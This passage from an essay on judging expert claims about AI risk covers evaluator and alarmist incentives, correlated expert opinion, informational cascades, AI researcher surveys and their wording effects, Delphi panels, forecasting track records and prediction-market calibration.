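An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its next study has some reason to go easy on that company. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic in May and November are evidence that it will criticise the company anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and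 Altman has supported giving them the same access as employees. If both companies followed through, evaluators would depend less on the documents companies choose to share.

### Incentives to alarm

People who warn about AI also have interests. A research group that studies catastrophic risk finds it easier to raise money when donors are worried. A frightening prediction brings invitations, readers and book sales. Even a developer can gain from a warning about its own technology, because a system that might threaten civilisation sounds like a powerful product, and because any strict rules that follow may burden smaller competitors more.

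Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes this kind of argument from the order of events. Anthropic raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed to go public, and only then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building. That sequence is a reason to look more closely at the warning, but it does not show that the warning is false, because the sequence would have been the same if the company had sincerely become worried over those months.

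Suppose a listener starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain warns in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, so a warning from this expert raises the estimate to 50%. A second expert, who benefits from attention, also warns in 90% of dangerous cases but in 60% of safe ones, so a warning from this expert raises it only to about 14%. The second expert's motive makes the warning much less informative, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. Similarly, an expert's financial interest in reassurance does not show that a system is dangerous.

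Critics can also usually find a motive to support whatever conclusion they prefer. Tech Trenches suspects Anthropic of warning when it suits the company. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its October filing to look like a normal business to investors. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* holds that Anthropic was right to issue its warning about self-improving AI and had, if anything, understated the risks. Each position has a plausible story about incentives behind it, but none of these stories can establish how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR's measurements bear directly on that question, regardless of anyone's motives.

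A listener can draw a stronger conclusion from a speaker's motive when the speaker could easily have produced better evidence. A company that wants to prove its system safe, and has the staff, data and computing power to do so, will normally present its best case. If that case is weak, the listener has some reason to think nothing stronger exists. This is Grossman and Milgrom's argument again, and it can mislead. The survey in Anthropic's February report was weak evidence, yet METR's other evidence supported the company's conclusion.

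It is fair to apply the same test to METR, whose donors presumably care about the dangers of AI. In both May and November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models under review was low, which an evaluator that raised the alarm whatever it found would not have done. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

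## What does agreement among many experts add?

A letter from a hundred experts saying that an AI risk is small gives a government a hundred separate pieces of evidence only if each expert examined the question independently and their mistakes are unrelated. Experts in one field share teachers, data and methods, and often have employers with the same interests, so when one of them is wrong, many of the others are probably wrong in the same direction.

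### The effective number of opinions

One reassurance from Expert B in the earlier example lowers a 10% chance of danger to 3.6%. If five experts as good as B examine a system separately and all five reassure, the chance falls to about 0.05%. If only one examines the system and the other four read and endorse that expert's report, the chance stays at 3.6%, even though the government still receives five reassurances.

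Most real cases lie somewhere between. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out the effect of partial dependence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). In the simplest version, n equally accurate experts each estimate a quantity, and each estimate is the truth plus an error. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two experts. It is 0 if one expert's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If the variance of each expert's error (its average squared size) is V, the variance of the error in the group's average is V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For a group of m experts with unrelated errors, it would be V / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

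m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts consulted | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent opinions, and another ninety add only about half an opinion. The total cannot exceed 1/r, however many experts agree. Two experts whose errors are unrelated are worth as much as a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, so a government usually gains more by finding an expert with different training and data than by adding more experts with similar backgrounds.

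Nobody can infer r from how much experts agree. Experts may agree because they are right, as astronomers do about the Earth orbiting the Sun, and the formula concerns only their errors. Measuring r requires many past questions with known answers, which do not exist for distant AI dangers. A policymaker can still roughly estimate r by asking what the experts have in common.

### Why experts make the same mistakes

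AI researchers attend the same few conferences and test their systems on the same benchmarks. If a benchmark misses an important ability, everyone who relies on it will underestimate the systems in the same way. Career choice also affects which views are common among experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The same reasoning applies to people who went into AI safety because they were already worried.

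Experts who agree may also be relying on the same source. Cotra, Lorica and Mowshowitz all wrote in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, and all three drew on METR's study of Anthropic. Each could have spotted a flaw in the study, and Lorica did point out how wide its range was, but their agreement does not amount to three separate measurements.

Agreement can also spread from one expert to the next. Suppose a hundred experts announce in turn whether a system is safe. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and before the tests, safety and danger were equally likely. The first two experts get a "safe" result and say so. The third gets a "danger" result but also says "safe", because two tests outweigh one. Every later expert reasons the same way and says "safe" whatever their own test found. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch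 described this process, called an informational cascade, in 1992.

If experts trust their own test whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the group in this example will settle on the wrong answer about 20% of the time. If all hundred had written down their test results before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. The experts in the cascade reason well and don't fear for their reputations; such fear would make the problem worse. A committee can prevent this loss of information with little effort by collecting written answers before its members meet.

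### Followers and reviewers

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds nothing, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio of that agreement is 1, the same as for a reflexive default. Goldman concluded that additional believers should sway a listener only if they are at least somewhat more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

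David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that if scientists are good at recognising reliable colleagues, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that experts are rarely followers of Goldman's kind, because an expert who accepts a colleague's result is usually still ready to reject it if something looks wrong.

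These replies make dependence less damaging, but they fit Goldman's test. Suppose Expert B's colleagues endorse every correct reassurance and 80% of the mistaken ones. One endorsement lowers the chance of danger from 3.6% to 2.9%. Ten endorsements lower it to 0.4%, as long as the colleagues check separately and do not all overlook the same flaw. Even weak reviewers are therefore useful in numbers, but colleagues who simply follow Expert B add no information, however many there are. When officials receive a joint letter, they can ask which signatories examined the evidence themselves and what would have made them refuse to sign.

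### Who answers a survey

Surveys largely avoid cascades because respondents answer privately, though shared training and sources still affect the answers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys on AI, which covers researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The series had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of a survey of people who had published in the previous year at six venues. Invitations reached 18,459 working addresses, and 15% of recipients took part. The invitation described the subject only vaguely and respondents could receive $50, which should have attracted some people with no strong feelings about AI risk. The researchers looked for signs that the people who answered differed from those who did not,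 and found none large enough to affect the results much.

A reader can test how much an undetected difference between respondents and non-respondents would matter. On one question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. If people with that view were twice as likely as others to answer the survey, their share among everyone invited would be about 23%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 17%. Strong self-selection could therefore more than halve the figure, but about one in six invited researchers would still hold that view.

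Other groups give quite different answers. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5% on a similar question. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, but this self-selection may explain only part of the gap, because they also answered more than two years later and the wording and answer format differed slightly.

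Even in a small group of leading researchers, views can differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, and they may also have absorbed their employers' expectations. An average of the two groups' views depends heavily on how many of each the organisers invite.

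### How wording changes the date

The first AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. Six years later, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a nearly identical date of 2059, later corrected to 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved up to 2047.

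The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the forecasts for occupations and tasks should be close. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for occupations was 2116, almost 70 years later than the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues could not tell why. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of obstacles to automation. Some may have included the time employers would need to adopt the machines, although the question said not to.

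A second wording effect appears within each question. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by a given date, and the other half by what date it would reach a given probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from 2023.

| When machines can do | Median probability within 20 years | Median number of years until a 50% chance |
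|---|---|---|
| every task | 30% | 20 |
| every occupation | 2% | 70 |

In one survey, researchers who were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task said in 20 years. Those who were asked how likely this was within 20 years said 30%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answers even more. An official who wanted reassurance could quote a 2% chance within 20 years from this survey, while one who wanted to raise the alarm could quote a 50% chance.

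Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for tasks, had received much more attention than the later one. He combines the answers to both questions into a range, in which the median expert sees a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is less likely to mislead than a single year, but it doesn't show which of the two inconsistent answers the researchers would stand by.

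The most recent edition in the series is the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The subtitle summarises the main findings. Because of the delay in publication, anyone who quotes the survey is citing opinions from before two years of rapid progress.

### How wording changes the risk

The 2023 survey also asked different groups of respondents three questions, each about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

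| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the total probability of extinction from AI advances. Respondents nevertheless gave it a higher probability, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. The differences are small compared with those for timelines, but they show that 5% is not a precise measurement.

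Headlines in January 2024 turned the result into a claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised this coverage. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that each respondent considered extinction or something similar in two questions, and that the median was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other.

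That answers the objection that one odd phrase produced the result, but the answer format could still have affected it, because all four versions asked for percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting, found such an effect in a 2023 survey of American college graduates. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. Others saw the odds of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

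The second format differed in both its examples and its scale, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Neither answer is obviously the respondents' real opinion. A percentage scale encourages people who mean "very unlikely" to write 1% or 5%, while a comparison with lightning suggests that the answer should be tiny. Many respondents probably had no number in mind before the survey.

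Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might protect them from so large an effect. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so further reflection seems unlikely to reduce their estimates to one in millions. These arguments are reasonable, but a direct test would be better. Until researchers run one, a government should be wary of comparing a percentage from one survey with odds from another, whichever looks more reassuring.

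The extinction result is much more useful for checking claims of consensus. In 2023, 68% of researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. It was therefore accurate to say that most AI researchers were optimistic, and also that most saw a real chance of catastrophe. An expert who tells a minister that the field considers such fears baseless is wrong about what researchers believe, even if the fears turn out to be baseless.

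### A panel of risk specialists

Respondents to a Delphi study answer anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in late 2025 to ask 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations took no additional measures against them. With practical mitigations, five remained above 10%, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 were above 5%.

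This study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. A single severe hurricane can exceed the financial threshold. The panel's 10% is therefore a much weaker claim than a 10% chance of a million deaths, and it cannot be compared with the extinction estimates in the AI Impacts surveys.

The risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent, with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. If they mostly described the same events, the chance could be close to 21.5%, the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. The study was designed to rank risks, and its ranking is more useful than any combined probability.

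Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line. The panel was also self-selected, and people who volunteer for three rounds of questions about AI risk probably consider the subject more important than the average AI researcher does. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, so it does not account for self-selection. A larger panel would narrow the interval even if everyone on it shared the same mistake.

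Participants who see each other's answers can correct a misunderstanding or learn of evidence they had missed, but their later answers are no longer independent. A reader can learn more by comparing the first and last rounds of answers. The final agreement deserves more weight if opinions moved after someone supplied a strong argument than if they merely drifted towards the average.

### A forecast about forecasters

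In 2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public for their forecasts about AI. One question in the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. FRI first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and independently develop cures for cancer.

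Survey participants predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Their answers are shares of votes, not probabilities of the scenarios, and experts with quite different beliefs can give the same answer. One expert might think rapid progress 23% likely and expect every panellist to judge correctly whether it had happened. Another might think it only 10% likely, but expect 86% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happened and 16% to choose it if it did not. This expert would also answer 23%, because 0.10 × 86% plus 0.90 × 16% is 23%.

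FRI worded the question indirectly so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but the panel's votes will be easy to count. However, the question and its scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one participant later said he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, while others predicted the vote.

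Another problem was that respondents had to choose one of three scenarios even if they expected less progress than the slowest one described. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. FRI replied that the words "best matching" covered respondents who expected less, and agreed to include those words when it presented the results.

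After outside readers pointed out the error about probabilities, FRI corrected its report. An update to *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, gives the new wording, which is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario fits best. This was one of 18 questions, and FRI says its main findings had other support. But for a policymaker it was among the most quotable results, and readers could discover the problem only by comparing the summary with the original question. Anyone who puts a survey result into a briefing should quote that question beside it.

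### What a median hides

The median is the middle answer, with half the respondents above it and half below, so it doesn't show how far apart they are. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, he found one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so a figure halfway between would describe hardly anyone.

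LEAP found a similar spread in 2025 when it asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. The median could have been the same if everybody had answered between 55% and 65%, but a government should treat the two results differently. Answers in that narrow range would show that the experts agreed, though they might all be wrong. In the actual panel, experts with access to much the same public evidence disagreed strongly, so an official could have asked someone from each end what they thought the other had overlooked.

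## What can a track record show about a rare or distant danger?

A good track record can show that someone is an expert at forecasting rain or elections, but it is far weaker evidence of expertise about a danger that is rare or decades away. This matters when experts disagree as widely as LEAP's panel did, because a government might then trust whoever has been right before. Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, began testing experts in the 1980s because of a similar dispute. Harford recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that highly regarded analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant.

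### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied professionals' errors, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces skill under two conditions. Certain signs must reliably precede certain outcomes, and people must be able to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. People can feel just as sure when neither condition holds, so an expert's confidence doesn't show that their intuition can be trusted.

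Weather forecasters meet both conditions. The atmosphere obeys stable physical laws, and forecasters who give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow find out the next day whether it rained, hundreds of times a year. *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* cites earlier research that found forecasters well calibrated, and attributes this to regular predictions, computer models and feedback. An expert who forecasts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to learn whether one forecast was right.

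One person can be skilled at some parts of a job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An AI engineer who predicts that a change will improve a model often finds out within days whether it did. The engineer doesn't learn from that experience how governments will respond to mass automation, or whether a system far more capable than any yet built will stay under control.

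Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for sensing which patients would soon develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing between patients, and so spread the disease and made the predictions come true. An expert whose reassurance persuades a government not to test a system also gets misleading feedback, because no problem comes to light. If a government instead heeds a warning and nothing goes wrong, the warning looks mistaken even if the precautions prevented the harm.

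### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) shows how professionals performed in a field with few regularities and slow feedback. Tetlock recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had given more than 80,000 probabilities. A typical question asked whether some quantity, such as a country's defence spending or a party's share of seats, would stay about the same, rise or fall.

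The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. About 15% of the outcomes that experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were no more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, though both groups beat undergraduates.

Tetlock also compared the experts with simple rules, such as predicting that the present situation or the latest trend would continue. The experts did not clearly beat these rules in any field, and formal statistical models did better than both. The experts knew far more about each country than the rules took into account, but they used that knowledge to justify predicting change too often.

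Tetlock borrowed an old distinction between hedgehogs, experts who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. The finding about hedgehogs applies as much to an expert who thinks AI always disappoints as to one who thinks exponential growth explains everything.

### How many cases a comparison needs

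Tetlock could rank experts because he had thousands of outcomes. Rare events provide far fewer. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of harm in each of many similar cases, and another gives 1%. A case without harm favours the second forecaster by a factor of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. A case with harm favours the first by a factor of 5, so it takes about 39 cases without harm to offset one with harm.

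If the true rate is p and the wrong forecaster says q, each case adds, on average, this much evidence for the right forecaster:

p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance in each case and another gives it 1%. If the first is right, each case adds an average of 0.041 to the natural log of the odds in that forecaster's favor. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 73 cases. If the forecaster who says 1% is right, it takes about 121.

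| The two forecasts | Average cases needed if the higher is right | Average cases needed if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 6 | 8 |
| 5% and 1% | 73 | 121 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 213 | 445 |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Seventy-three questions about what AI models will achieve this year all depend on progress at the same few companies, so they provide much less evidence than 73 independent questions would. Similarly, a hundred experts who share the same errors provide only as much evidence as a few independent experts.

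A catastrophe that can happen only once is even harder to judge from a track record. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another at 0.12%, and both spread the risk evenly over 77 years. The first forecaster then gives a 97.1% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second gives 99.98%. Ten such years favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03. A listener who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now put the chance that the second was right at 50.7%.

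Even reaching 2100 safely would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.25. At the same yearly rates, it would take over a thousand safe years for the odds to reach 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the first forecaster by about 186 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

Years without a catastrophe are more informative when a forecaster expects danger soon. If someone gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within five years, they give only a 10% chance of none, so five years without one would count heavily against them. If a forecaster expects no danger until AI can run whole companies, quiet years before then don't test the forecast.

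### Comparing forecasters with a no-change rule

Someone who predicts every year that a disaster will not happen has a perfect record until it does, like the rock in Alexander's story. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, that person has a 67% chance of a perfect record after twenty years.

The remedy, as with Finley's tornado forecasts, is to compare the expert with a rule that anyone could follow. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* does this for sport by examining whether public expert forecasts add anything to the assumption that this season will resemble the last. Forecasters often express the difference as a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the expert's Brier score to the rule's. It is zero if the expert matches the rule and negative if the expert does worse. Suppose an event happens in 5% of cases.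 A forecaster who always says 0% is right 95% of the time, but has a skill score of −0.05 against a rule that always says 5%.

For AI, a "no change" forecast can mean that next year's systems will do what this year's do, or that they will improve as fast as they did last year. The first forecast is easy to beat in a field that is improving quickly, so policymakers should test both sceptics' predictions of stagnation and enthusiasts' predictions of sudden leaps against the second.

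### What a usable record contains

A forecaster's record is usable if it includes every prediction they made, and if each prediction has a date, is specific enough to be proved wrong, and has been scored. "AI will hit a wall" and "AI will soon change everything" have no dates and are too vague to be proved wrong.

Leaving out failures can make guesswork look like skill. If a thousand commentators each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about eleven of them will get at least nine right. A journalist who looks for commentators with good records will find those eleven. An official can avoid this mistake by choosing experts before checking their records and counting everything they predicted.

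The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report grades them a year later without changing the wording. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count for half. Counting partial hits makes a much bigger difference for the 2025 predictions, raising the rate from 20% to 45%, because there were two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

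Many of the misses were events predicted too early rather than predictions that were wholly wrong. In 2023 the writers predicted that a group would spend over $1 billion training one model within a year, but it took longer. They accept that late events count as misses, and note that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". But they give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how good 48% is. It would be impressive if informed people had given the events a 20% chance, and poor if they had given them 70%.

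A newer database called the Prediction Archive uses AI to collect and grade tens of thousands of public predictions. In *The Prediction Archive*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) writes that he was surprised to be its top-ranked individual. Bryan Caplan, another economist, had a higher success rate but had made fewer predictions. The archive ranks people by the Wilson score, which allows for the uncertainty in small samples. At the usual 95% confidence level, 85 correct predictions out of 100 give a score of 77%, while nine out of ten give only 60%.

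This corrects for luck but not for easy questions. Tabarrok also warns that the AI sometimes seems to mark comments about current events as predictions, and he recommends treating the numbers with caution.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept an unusually full record for a sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He worded most of them as "no earlier than" or "by" a given year, and marked a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

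Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions have "held up pretty well" and that he was a little too optimistic overall. He graded seven more midway through the year in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which left 19 open.

| Prediction | Date | Situation in mid-2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo aiming for ten major cities | Right |
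| A major city reserves a substantial area for driverless cars | Not before 2027 | None has | Right |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right |
| A robot physically helps elderly people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task | Right |
| Robots in use carry parcels from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Right |
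| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | Not before 2027 | Occasional flights only | Right |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Both companies have paused flights | Wrong |

These results come from Brooks's own account, and he graded three of the hits eighteen months before their dates. In all six hits he predicted that something would not happen yet, and the miss was the only one of the seven predictions that required something to happen. Someone who answered "not yet" to all seven would have done better than he did.

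That comparison is a little harsh, because many people in 2018 expected much faster progress. Brooks remembers that some took offence at his pessimism about electric cars. Measured against those expectations, his record is good evidence that he can judge how slowly robots and vehicles reach the public, but weaker evidence that he would recognise something moving quickly. He did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. This does not appear as an error in his tables because he had made no prediction about it. Also missing from the tables is a forecast he nearly made that Bitcoin would fall to $200. He wisely dropped it because he knew too little about the subject, but a track record cannot show how often a forecaster's unpublished hunches were wrong.

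The AI entries depend more on interpretation. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a success, though he admits he had no idea it would be them and was lucky with the date. Yet the same scorecard describes these models as built from many-layered neural networks, which is what deep learning means. A stricter grader would say that nothing beyond deep learning has taken over. Brooks also expected that no laboratory would demonstrate, before 2023, a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and avoids obvious repetition. ChatGPT was available to the public in November 2022, but whether it met that description is debatable.

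Driverless taxis raise a similar problem. Brooks predicted that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would not arrive before 2032, but Waymo already appears to offer one. He argues that Waymo has not delivered what companies promised in 2018, because remote staff still help the cars. That distinction is reasonable for an engineer, but the prediction was too pessimistic for a city that wants to know when cars without drivers will appear on its streets. The forecaster and an independent judge can prevent such disputes by agreeing in advance on what would count as the predicted event.

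### A million resolved forecasts

In October 2026, the journal *PNAS* published a much larger test by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, whose preprint was titled *The knowability of the future*. They checked 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms. Three of them, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. The fourth, Metaculus, collects forecasts without trading. The questions covered twelve subjects and ran from hours to years.

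NEWSru.co.il's *Israeli Scientists Tried to Answer a Question* (2026) reports that the platforms' forecasts were well calibrated overall, even a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later forecasts improved mostly by better separating events that happened from those that didn't. But the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events involving elections.

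Good overall calibration can hide biases like these. Suppose a platform gives a 30% chance to each of 100 possible conflicts, 20 of which happen, and to each of 100 possible election results, 40 of which happen. Overall, 30% of the events happen, although the forecasts were ten points too high for conflicts and ten points too low for elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varies with the subject and with how long the contract has left to run.

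The preprint suggested that the future might be "statistically knowable" earlier and more broadly than people assume. The published abstract, which Tabarrok quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), is more careful. It stresses that the platforms do not provide certainty about individual events, and points to systematic errors in "highly consequential areas".

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to relying on calibration, because a market can be well calibrated without giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Decker compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts and found that the markets consistently did better, except against sports bookmakers. In geopolitics they also beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. The markets therefore add information, at least on the questions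 people trade.

The platforms in the study overestimated technology events, so it is fair to discount exciting forecasts about AI on similar questions with near dates. But this bias is an average over many technology questions, and it does not show whether a crowd's estimate of a rare disaster is too high or too low. When a cruise ship reported a hantavirus outbreak in May 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price had fallen to 5% by the time Scientific American published *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The first figure may have been an overreaction or a sensible response to little information, and one outbreak is not enough to tell which.

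### From short questions to distant ones

An expert with an excellent record on one-year questions may say that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 is 0.1%. The record is evidence of good habits, such as starting from base rates and paying attention to new facts. Those habits should help with any question, but there are several reasons to doubt that the expert will be as accurate about extinction by 2100.

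Accuracy usually declines with distance. Tetlock's experts did best on questions about the next year and were close to guessing at three to five years. Tetlock and three colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range skill therefore exists for some slow-moving subjects, but AI has been changing much faster than nuclear proliferation or borders. Nobody has 25 years of scored forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's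 main weaknesses.

The probabilities may also be smaller than any the expert has had to defend. Separating 0.1% from 1% takes hundreds of independent outcomes (see the table of cases), more than most forecasters have at such low probabilities. Human extinction is even harder to judge from the record, because survivors would see no past extinction whether the risk had been low or they had been lucky.

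A record on AI questions is more relevant than one on elections, because it tests the expert's understanding of how AI develops. Someone who has repeatedly overestimated or underestimated what AI could do a year later should be less sure about the next twenty years. But a sceptic and a worried expert may agree about AI in 2027 and disagree only about what happens once it exceeds human abilities. They will then get the same score on questions about the years before that, however many they answer. The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, has allowed a partial test of how short-range accuracy relates to long-range beliefs about AI.

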